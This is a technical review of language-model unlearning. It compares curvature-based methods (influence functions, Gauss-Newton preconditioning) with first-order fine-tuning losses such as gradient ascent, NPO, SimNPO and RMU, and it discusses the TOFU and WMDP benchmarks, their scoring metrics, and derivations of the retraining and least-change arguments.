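# Does curvature information improve language-model unlearning over first-order fine-tuning?

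## How models are made to forget, and how forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that its behaviour no longer shows some of what it learned in training. The idea grew out of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but by the time someone invokes it, the data may already have shaped a model. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The surest way to remove the effect of some data is to retrain the model without it. A large language model, which is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, is far too expensive to retrain for every request. Most work therefore relies on fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers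 that determine its outputs.

This fine-tuning is usually first-order. It calculates which way to move each weight to make the model forget, then moves it slightly that way. Second-order methods also use curvature, which describes how the best direction changes as the weights move. In *SOUL*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to language-model unlearning and knew of no earlier study of optimizer choice in that setting. A full table of the curvature for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method uses an estimate, which requires memory, computing time and tuning of extra settings. To justify these demands, curvature should bring forgetting closer to the target, reduce damage to the rest of the model, or make the forgetting harder to undo. Whether it does depends partly on the target, which is not the same in every unlearning paper.

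### Two goals under one name

Take a company that wants its model to forget a batch of documents, the forget set. It might want the model it would have had if those documents had never been in the training data. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, call this approximate retraining. They write it as $\theta \approx \theta_{D_R}$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_R$ is the retain set (the data to keep) and $\theta_{D_R}$ are the weights that come from training on the retain set alone. Or the company may just want the model to stop producing certain material, wherever the model got it from. McKinney and colleagues call that output suppression:

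$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_F(\theta) \;-\; \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot|x),\, p_\theta(\cdot|x))\big]$$

The first term rises as the forget-set outputs become less likely. The second penalizes any change in the model's outputs on the retain set, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures this change as a difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they agree. In this work, specificity means keeping that difference small on unrelated inputs.

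The two goals can require opposite outcomes. A model that never trained on a document may still answer questions about it correctly, because it learned the same facts elsewhere or can work them out. Under approximate retraining, those correct answers should stay. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe the extreme case: if the model never memorized the forget set in particular, approximate retraining should leave it unchanged, whereas removing the concept behind the forget set would take a large change. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample, and call the narrower goal of approximate retraining "untraining".

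Their version of unlearning still uses as its reference a model retrained without any instance of the concept. Nobody can list every instance of dangerous knowledge scattered through a web-scale training corpus, so the reference model can't be trained, and experiments on such knowledge use suppression instead.

This confusion over terms has had practical effects. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when the forget set contained every corrupted example but failed catastrophically when it contained only some of them. They also discuss models that, after gradient-based unlearning, stopped producing the target sentence but still produced paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the goal is to remove the knowledge, but it may not be if the goal is to undo the effect of one particular text.

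### The forgetting losses

Nearly all the fine-tuning methods share one form, which Jia and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

with a forget loss $\ell_f$ on the forget set, a retain loss $\ell_r$ on the retain set and a number $\lambda$ that balances them. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent (GA) raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set, which is $-\log p$ for a correct answer of probability $p$. It has no retain term, and the problem is that the loss has no upper bound. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the damage to a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, which gives more weight to tokens as the model finds them less likely. In a simple classifier, the slope of $p$ shrinks at the same time, so the update approaches a constant size instead of fading to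 zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifts steadily from its starting point, loses its general ability and ends up writing gibberish.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set, so one part of each step lowers the probability of forget-set answers and the other maintains the probability of retain-set answers. This helps, but the forget term is still unbounded and can outweigh the retain term after enough steps.

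Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces that term with one that has a floor. Zhang and colleagues started from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ for question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model, so their ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The loss cannot fall below zero, and as an answer becomes unlikely, suppressing it further reduces the loss less and less. The gradient weights each example by $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, this weight drops to about 0.02 once the answer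 is a hundred times less likely than it was. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model's parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO the parameters keep moving, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

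SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the original model from the formula. Under NPO the original model's probabilities help decide how hard to push on each example, which the paper regards as a bias. SimNPO goes by the current model's log-probability divided by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

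where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a margin, often zero. This loss has the same floor. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that nothing in it ties the model to its starting point, and found that models trained with it often wandered off and lost much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, rather than on output probabilities. The loss is $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a constant. The first term pushes hidden states on forget text towards the random vector $c\,u$, and the second keeps those on retain text close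 to their original values.

### Slope, curvature and the optimizer

The derivative of a function of one variable is its slope, and the second derivative is the rate at which that slope changes. A model's loss is a function of all its weights, so it has a slope along each one. The gradient is the list of these slopes. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes.

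Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$. At $a = b = 1$ the gradient is $(100, 1)$. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves $a$ to its best value, 0, but moves $b$ only to 0.99. A much larger step would make $a$ overshoot 0 and land farther away than it started. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Here that divides the first component by 100 and the second by 1, so both weights reach 0 in one step. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix before taking the step is called preconditioning.

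The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ measures something else, namely how much the model's outputs change when the weights do. For a small move $\delta$ of the weights, McKinney and colleagues use the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta,\, p_{\theta+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top G\, \delta$$

averaged over the retain set. If the right-hand side is near zero, the move barely disturbs anything on that data. It can never be negative, whereas the Hessian of a network's loss can have directions of negative curvature, and these may send a Newton step the wrong way. For language models $G$ is the same as the Fisher information matrix, a quantity from statistics, and papers use both names. $G$ is often close to having no inverse, so practitioners add a small constant along its diagonal, which they call damping.

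Estimates of curvature differ most in how they treat interactions between weights. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum $a + b$. Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a full curvature matrix $G$ with 1 in all four entries correctly gives $\delta^\top G \delta = 0$ for this change $\delta$. A diagonal estimate keeps one number per weight and omits the interactions, so it gives 2 and would restrict a harmless change. It also gives 2 for raising both weights by 1, when the true value is 4.

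AdamW, the usual first-order optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that without the running averages and weight decay, only the sign of the gradient is left, so every weight moves the same distance, up or down. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) defines the diagonal Fisher estimate as an average of squared gradients for each weight. This is closely related to what AdamW divides by, so AdamW is a diagonal preconditioner too. An experiment that compares AdamW with a diagonal second-order method therefore compares two ways of scaling the updates to individual weights, and provides little evidence about curvature in any fuller sense.

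Any of these losses can be combined with any of these optimizers. The loss defines what training should minimize, and the optimizer turns the gradient into a step. Curvature usually enters through the optimizer, as a preconditioner, but it can also enter through the objective, for instance when training seeks weights around which the loss stays flat. The two routes are partly interchangeable. McKinney and colleagues, for example, take the KL penalty that other methods put in the loss and build it into the update rule as $G$. If a paper changes both the loss and the optimizer and then beats NPO run with AdamW, either change could explain the improvement, so isolating the effect of curvature requires a comparison with the loss held fixed.

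### TOFU and the retrained model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a retrained model to compare with, which real unlearning requests almost never have. Its dataset contains 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. A model is first fine-tuned on all of them, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). Since the authors appear nowhere else, the retrained model can be made by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

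The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question it divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a true one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over false answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for answer length. The true answer $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. A false answer keeps the sentence but changes a fact. For example, one invented author writes historical fiction, and a false answer changes the genre to "Romance". A model that has learned about the author has a low ratio, and forgetting should raise it.

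How far it should rise depends on the retrained model. Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value, roughly the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For Llama-2-7B before any unlearning, on the 10% split, Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, word overlap with the right answer, and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on facts about the world. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a single low number reduces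 it sharply.

Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap, and scores from different splits are not directly comparable. With the 40 questions of the 1% split, the two distributions have to differ by about 0.30 at some point before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10% split, a difference of about 0.10 is enough. A high value means only that the test found no significant difference in this one statistic. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared whole output distributions and found that most methods markedly improved forget quality, but the unlearned models still gave a retrained model's answers much lower probability than other retrained models did. The reference model also varies somewhat with the random seed used in training, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds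 for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for repeating the original training with several seeds.

Forget quality also depends on when unlearning stops. Under gradient ascent, it rises to a peak as the model's behaviour approaches that of the retrained model, then falls sharply as the model moves past it. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch (a pass through the forget set) where its forget quality was highest. This is a fair way to show what a method can reach, but finding that epoch requires the retrained model, and having that model would make unlearning unnecessary.

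Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU gives every method the exact forget and retain sets, which real requests rarely include, and that it does not cover harmful behaviours. The model also learned TOFU's facts in a few epochs of fine-tuning at the end of training. Facts spread through years of web text may well be stored differently in the weights, so a good TOFU score is weak evidence that a method can remove them.

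### WMDP and hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers the other goal. Li and colleagues assembled multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The model is pretrained and is not fine-tuned before unlearning. Each question has four options, so unlearning counts as successful if accuracy ends up near 25%, the level expected from guessing. To check for damage, researchers also run MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and hope that the score doesn't change.

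WMDP has no retrained model to compare against. *Position* (2026), in its critique of terminology, concludes that the benchmark measures the suppression of a capability and cannot show equivalence to retraining. That seems right, and it is not a problem if suppression is the goal. Still, an accuracy of 25% is equally compatible with a model that has lost the knowledge and one that has only stopped picking the right letter.

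The 25% target, which is chance accuracy, also has problems. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual review of 128 of the cybersecurity questions, in which 20 were judged harmless. Its model, Gemma 2 9B, had 58% accuracy before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%, so a method that reaches 25% has probably removed knowledge it should have left. *SHRED* (2026) tested whether the forget texts supplied with WMDP contain the answers by searching them for longer words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. Removing what a model learned from those texts should therefore leave much of its accuracy intact, especially in cybersecurity. A method that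 lowers accuracy to chance has generalized beyond its forget set, which is desirable if the goal is suppression but an error if the goal is to approximate retraining.

MMLU is a coarse check on damage because most of its 57 subjects are far from virology or hacking, while the damage would be expected mostly in harmless knowledge close to those topics. Ataee and Triantafillou measured this nearby damage for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to the model, increased about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same fields, but stayed flat on general Wikipedia text. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also tests for nearby damage, using 100 safe questions per domain that GPT-5.2 wrote to match the hazardous ones in technical depth and phrasing. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The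 main claimed advantage of curvature methods is that they preserve outputs that should not change, so a test that misses nearby damage is a bigger problem for them than for most methods.

### Combining the scores

Papers long used different code, metrics and settings even on the same benchmark. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put nine unlearning algorithms and sixteen metrics into one framework that covers TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. To test the metrics, they trained 30 models on data that included the TOFU forget set in some form and 30 on data that did not, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. But it scored only 0.43 on a test of whether a metric's result still held after the model was briefly retrained on the forgotten data.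 Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model can complete from a partial prompt, performed best overall.

Dorna and colleagues rank methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of three scores, for memorization, privacy and utility. The memorization score combines extraction strength, the truth ratio and two similar measures, and a higher score means less knowledge remains. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. This score is higher when the model is closer to the retrained model. The utility score combines model utility with the fluency of answers to forget-set questions.

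Forgetting too much can lower a method's privacy score. GradDiff scored 0.97 for memorization, far above the retrained model's 0.31, but only 0.003 for privacy, because it had forgotten so much that it no longer resembled a model that had never known the material. Its overall score was 0.009. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible and hold that this usually has the same result as removing the data's influence, but it does not when a method overshoots as badly as GradDiff did.

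SimNPO ranked first with 0.53, against 0.58 for the retrained model, and lost no utility, so the drift that *Unlearning That Lasts* reported is not inevitable. However, combining the scores another way produces a very different ranking, as Dorna and colleagues warn. Tuning may matter even more. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials per method and chose among them by memorization and utility only, since the privacy score needs a retrained model, and NPO scored 0.15. Choi and colleagues report 0.69 for NPO with AdamW on the 10% split, using Llama-3.2-1B. The two tables scale their scores differently, and the retrained model scores 0.72 in the second. Still, NPO reaches about a quarter of the retrained model's score in the first paper and nearly all of it in the second, and neither result uses curvature.

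## Why curvature should help: two arguments and their premises

If tuning alone can raise NPO from a quarter of the retrained model's score to nearly all of it, we need a reason to expect curvature to improve on a well-tuned first-order method. Researchers have given two. The retraining argument is that a curvature-corrected step lands near the weights that training without the forget set would have produced. The least-change argument is that such a step forgets as much as possible for a given amount of damage to the model's other behavior. Both lead to nearly the same formula, an inverse curvature matrix times the gradient of the forget loss, and papers often present them together. But their premises are quite different, and most of the retraining argument's premises are false for language models.

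### Estimating the retrained model

The retraining argument comes from influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point were missing. Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and Jia and colleagues wrote out the derivation for language-model unlearning.

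Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, $\ell(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimize $J$. Now turn down the weight of the forget set by an adjustable amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ J(\theta) - \varepsilon \sum_{z \in D_F} \ell(z, \theta) \Big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is the original model. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the forget examples cancel out of the average, leaving only the retain set, so $\theta(1/N)$ is the retrained model. Finding it exactly would require retraining, but we can approximate it by computing the derivative of $\theta(\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ and extrapolating linearly to $\varepsilon = 1/N$.

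The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \sum_{z \in D_F} \nabla \ell(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0) = \sum_{D_F} \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ and following the line as far as $\varepsilon = 1/N$ gives

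$$\theta_{D_R} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_F} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

This is one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, preconditioned by the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang interpret $H^{-1}$ as the resistance of the other training examples. Removing an example can move the weights a long way in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. The derivation also determines the step length, which ordinary gradient ascent leaves to trial and error.

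A model with a single weight shows how accurate the approximation is under otherwise ideal conditions. Suppose the model learns the average of ten numbers, nine 0s and one 10, by minimizing $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. Training gives $\theta^* = 1$, and retraining without the 10 would give 0. The forget gradient is $1 - 10 = -9$ and the Hessian $H$ is 1, so the formula moves the weight by $-0.9$, to 0.1, which is 90% of the way to the retrained value. If five of the ten numbers are 10s, training gives 5 and retraining without them would again give 0, but the formula gives 2.5. In this model, the fraction of the distance remaining equals the fraction of the data removed, because $H$ still includes the curvature of the removed examples. A Newton step on the retain loss, which uses the retain set's Hessian and divides by the number of retained examples, gives exactly 0 in both cases.

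### Where the retraining argument fails

The derivation requires a model that has converged to a minimum, an invertible Hessian, a removal small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and a good estimate of the Hessian. Logistic regression with some regularization comes close to meeting all four conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes from retraining without each image.

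Language models don't meet the convergence premise, because developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum. If the gradient of $J$ isn't zero, retraining without an example also lets the model fit the remaining data better, which can swamp the effect of the removal. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the possible sources of error by retraining networks under a series of modified objectives. In their small transformer language model, incomplete convergence contributed the most error. Across five image networks, the estimates were close to useless for predicting how retraining from scratch would change test loss, with correlations between estimated and actual effects ranging from $-0.55$ to 0.45.

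Part of that mismatch arises because the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, whereas retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum. This is less of a problem for TOFU than for most cases, because its retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights as the original. When the data to be forgotten was used in pretraining, retraining can't start from the pretrained weights, because they already reflect that data.

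The premise that the Hessian is invertible also fails. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most eigenvalues of Llama-2's Hessian on TOFU were close to zero and some were negative. The eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Applying the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component in each direction by the corresponding eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies that component by 10,000, and a negative eigenvalue reverses it. A pseudo-inverse skips the eigenvalues that are exactly zero but keeps the tiny ones, so it still produces enormous steps. Damping by a constant $\lambda$ replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i + \lambda$, which helps only if $\lambda$ is large enough, but if it is too large, the model barely changes. Bui and colleagues propose a way to set the damping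 automatically, since the theory of retraining gives no value for it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the more general claim that trained networks have singular or indefinite Hessians and that the classical formula is undefined.

The many near-zero eigenvalues also undermine the idea that there is a single retrained model. A network large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly already has about the lowest possible loss on the retain set, so training on the retain set alone could have produced it, even though it remembers the forget set. This fits Bui and colleagues' observation that continuing gradient descent on the retained data removes too little. In such a network, the gradient on each forget example is also nearly zero, and the formula multiplies it by a nearly infinite inverse.

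The size of the removal also matters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes influence functions as inherently local because they are derived from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of a small image network's training data. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work which found that influence functions rank groups of removed examples well but can be far off on the size of the effect. For unlearning, that would mean the update's direction is usable but its length is unreliable. In the averaging example, when a tenth of the data is removed, as in TOFU's largest split, the update falls short by only a tenth of the distance, but nothing guarantees that the error would be as small in a neural network.

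The premise about estimating the Hessian has the most encouraging evidence. Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives better predictions of retraining, which isn't obvious when the formula's other premises are false. They trained fully connected networks on 1,797 images of digits, keeping the networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. More accurate curvature gave better predictions. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by a version of the Gauss-Newton matrix that ignores interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence.

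After only 10 passes through the data in that experiment, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for under 4% of the approximation error but about 72% of the loss in predictive quality. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for about 5% of that loss. So the Gauss-Newton matrix is a good substitute for the Hessian in predicting retraining mainly when a network has nearly converged, and language models don't meet that condition.

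#### Tests on language models

Tests on language models themselves give mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on harmless examples mixed with 20 harmful ones, then checked whether influence functions could trace the model's harmful answers back to the harmful examples. When these made up 8% of the data, a standard method picked one out on Llama-2 0.3% of the time with curvature and 0.1% without it. On Mistral, both versions scored 21.2%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts scored above 95% on both models. The study estimated curvature with an iterative method, not K-FAC, so its results are weak evidence about the better estimates.

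In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test that included K-FAC. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. K-FAC was the most consistent method at finding these sentences, and the version without curvature was always the weakest. But facts were hard for every method. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one.

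These experiments test which data caused a behaviour, whereas in unlearning the forget set is given and the open question is how the weights should change. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a more direct test. It fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on random halves of a dataset and compared the resulting losses with EK-FAC's predictions. The rank correlation between them was about 0.2 at best, out of a maximum of 1.

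Li, Zhao and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that changing a model's weights need not change its behaviour. Two sets of weights can be far apart and give the same answers. The retraining argument is about reaching a particular point in weight space, but TOFU measures behaviour.

#### What influence functions estimate instead

Still, Bae and colleagues did not conclude that influence functions are worthless. They found a different quantity that the estimates match well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 on the same five image networks. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, and it is the solution of

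$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\, \ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

where $z$ is the example to remove, $\theta_s$ stands for the weights at which training happened to stop, and $D$ measures how far the outputs $f$ have moved from the original model's. The solution raises the loss on the removed example while keeping the outputs on the training data, and the weights themselves, close to where they were. With the loss that language models use, $D$ is the KL divergence. This is then the output-suppression objective from the previous section, with the training set in place of the retain set and an added charge for distance.

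Researchers who use influence functions on language models have largely accepted this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it along with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence as a response to extra weight on a sentence rather than a prediction of retraining. For unlearning, this means the retraining argument becomes the least-change argument once it is repaired for real networks. McKinney and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they present the retraining derivation as extra motivation, say its errors are unknown for neural networks, and offer no guarantee based on it.

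Jia and colleagues took a different approach. They acknowledged that a single influence step loses accuracy because it relies on a linear approximation and an estimated Hessian, but expected many smaller steps to correct this. That is plausible for Newton steps on the retain loss, which stop when the retain gradient reaches zero, but preconditioned gradient ascent on the forget loss has no such stopping point. After the first step, the retraining derivation no longer determines how far to go, and the method becomes ordinary iterative unlearning with a different optimizer.

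### Forgetting with the least change elsewhere

The least-change argument starts with the damage, which is the average KL divergence, over the retain set, between the original model's outputs and its outputs after a weight change $\delta$. The damage is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so $\delta = 0$ is a minimum. The slope there is zero, so the approximation from the previous section, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$, has no first-order term.

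*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the matrix here is the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$. The second derivative of the damage, its Hessian, is the sum of two terms. The first, $G$, comes from how the divergence curves as the outputs change. The second comes from how the outputs curve as the weights change, and it is multiplied by the slope of the divergence. That slope is zero at the original model, so the Hessian there is exactly $G$. In the retraining argument, $G$ only approximates the Hessian, and the approximation is good mainly when the model already predicts its training data almost perfectly.

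This argument does not require the original model to have been trained to convergence, because the damage is measured against the original model's own outputs and is therefore at its minimum for that model.

The rest is a constrained maximization. Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss, so that a small change $\delta$ raises the forget loss by about $g^\top\delta$. The aim is to make this as large as possible while the damage stays within a budget $c$:

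$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\, \delta^\top G\, \delta \le c$$

At the best point, the gradient of the objective is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $g = \mu G\delta$ for some number $\mu$, and therefore $\delta = G^{-1}g/\mu$. Choosing $\mu$ to use up the whole budget gives

$$\delta = \sqrt{2c}\; \frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}, \qquad g^\top\delta = \sqrt{2c \; g^\top G^{-1} g}$$

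McKinney and colleagues build this scaling into their method. Dividing by $\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}$ makes a given step-size setting cause about the same KL divergence each time, even if the damping changes.

A first-order step along $g$ with the same budget raises the forget loss by $\sqrt{2c}\; g^\top g / \sqrt{g^\top G g}$. The preconditioned step raises it by at least as much, and the two are equal when $Gg$ is a multiple of $g$, for instance when all directions have the same curvature. The benefit of curvature information therefore depends on whether the forget gradient mixes directions that raise the retain loss a lot with directions that raise it only a little.

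### Worked examples

A simple example has two weights, with $G = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. Raising either weight causes forgetting at the same rate, but moving the first does 100 times as much damage as moving the second by the same amount. The budget here is $\delta^\top G\delta = 1$; any other budget would scale all the results equally.

The first-order step is $\delta = t(1,1)$. Its damage term is $101t^2$, so $t = 0.0995$, and the forget loss rises by $2t = 0.199$. The preconditioned direction is $G^{-1}g = (0.01, 1)$, which barely moves the first weight, where changes do the most damage. The forget loss then rises by $\sqrt{0.01 + 1} = 1.005$, about five times as much for the same damage. AdamW's first step is also along $(1,1)$ here, because it moves every weight equally far.

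A diagonal estimate is enough in that example, because the weights don't interact. Now let

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (1, 0)$$

Only the first weight affects the forget set, but both affect the retain set, and in much the same way. The first-order step moves the first weight by 1 and gains 1. A diagonal estimate keeps the 1s on the diagonal and drops the off-diagonal 0.9s, so it gives the same step. The full matrix gives a direction proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. Lowering the second weight undoes most of the retain-set damage from raising the first without reducing forgetting, so the first weight can move further. The gain rises to $1/\sqrt{0.19} = 2.29$.

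Both examples show the largest advantage that curvature information can give for their range of curvatures. When the largest curvature is $\kappa$ times the smallest, Kantorovich's inequality limits the advantage to $(\kappa+1)/(2\sqrt{\kappa})$. The curvatures in a language model span a far wider range, so the limit is much higher, but the advantage for a real forget gradient may be far below it.

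A poor curvature estimate can also be worse than none. Suppose $G$ has diagonal entries 100 and 1 and off-diagonal entries 9.9, and $g = (-0.1, 1)$. The plain gradient happens to point in a direction where the two weights' effects on the retain set cancel, and it gains 7.14 under the same budget. Using the full matrix raises the gain slightly, to 7.16. With the diagonal estimate, the step barely moves the first weight, so the effects no longer cancel and the gain is only 1.01.

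#### First-order training with a penalty

Adding a KL penalty on the retain set to a first-order method's loss does not give the same protection, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the original model. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first step and starts to correct the update only after some damage has occurred. In the example with $G = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, the maximum of $g^\top\delta - \tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ is at $(0.01, 1)$, which one preconditioned step reaches exactly. Plain gradient steps of size 0.01 bring the first coordinate to its optimal value in one step but need about 460 steps to bring the second within 1%.

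In the quadratic picture, both methods end at the same weights and curvature only gets there faster, which limits what the argument can establish. Curvature could still lead to a better final model if first-order training stops too early, becomes unstable or relies on noisy information. McKinney and colleagues emphasize the noise. A first-order method estimates its effect on the retain set from a small batch at each step, while $G$ can pool information from the entire retain set before the first step. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns practical optimization, so only experiments with well-tuned first-order baselines can settle it.

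### The premises of the least-change argument

The step has to be small because the damage is approximately quadratic, and the forget loss approximately linear, only near the original weights. This is hard to reconcile with unlearning, which aims to change the model's answers on the forget set a great deal. Taking several steps and refitting $G$ before each one makes these approximations more accurate, but $G$ then measures change from the latest model instead of the original, and the small damages can add up.

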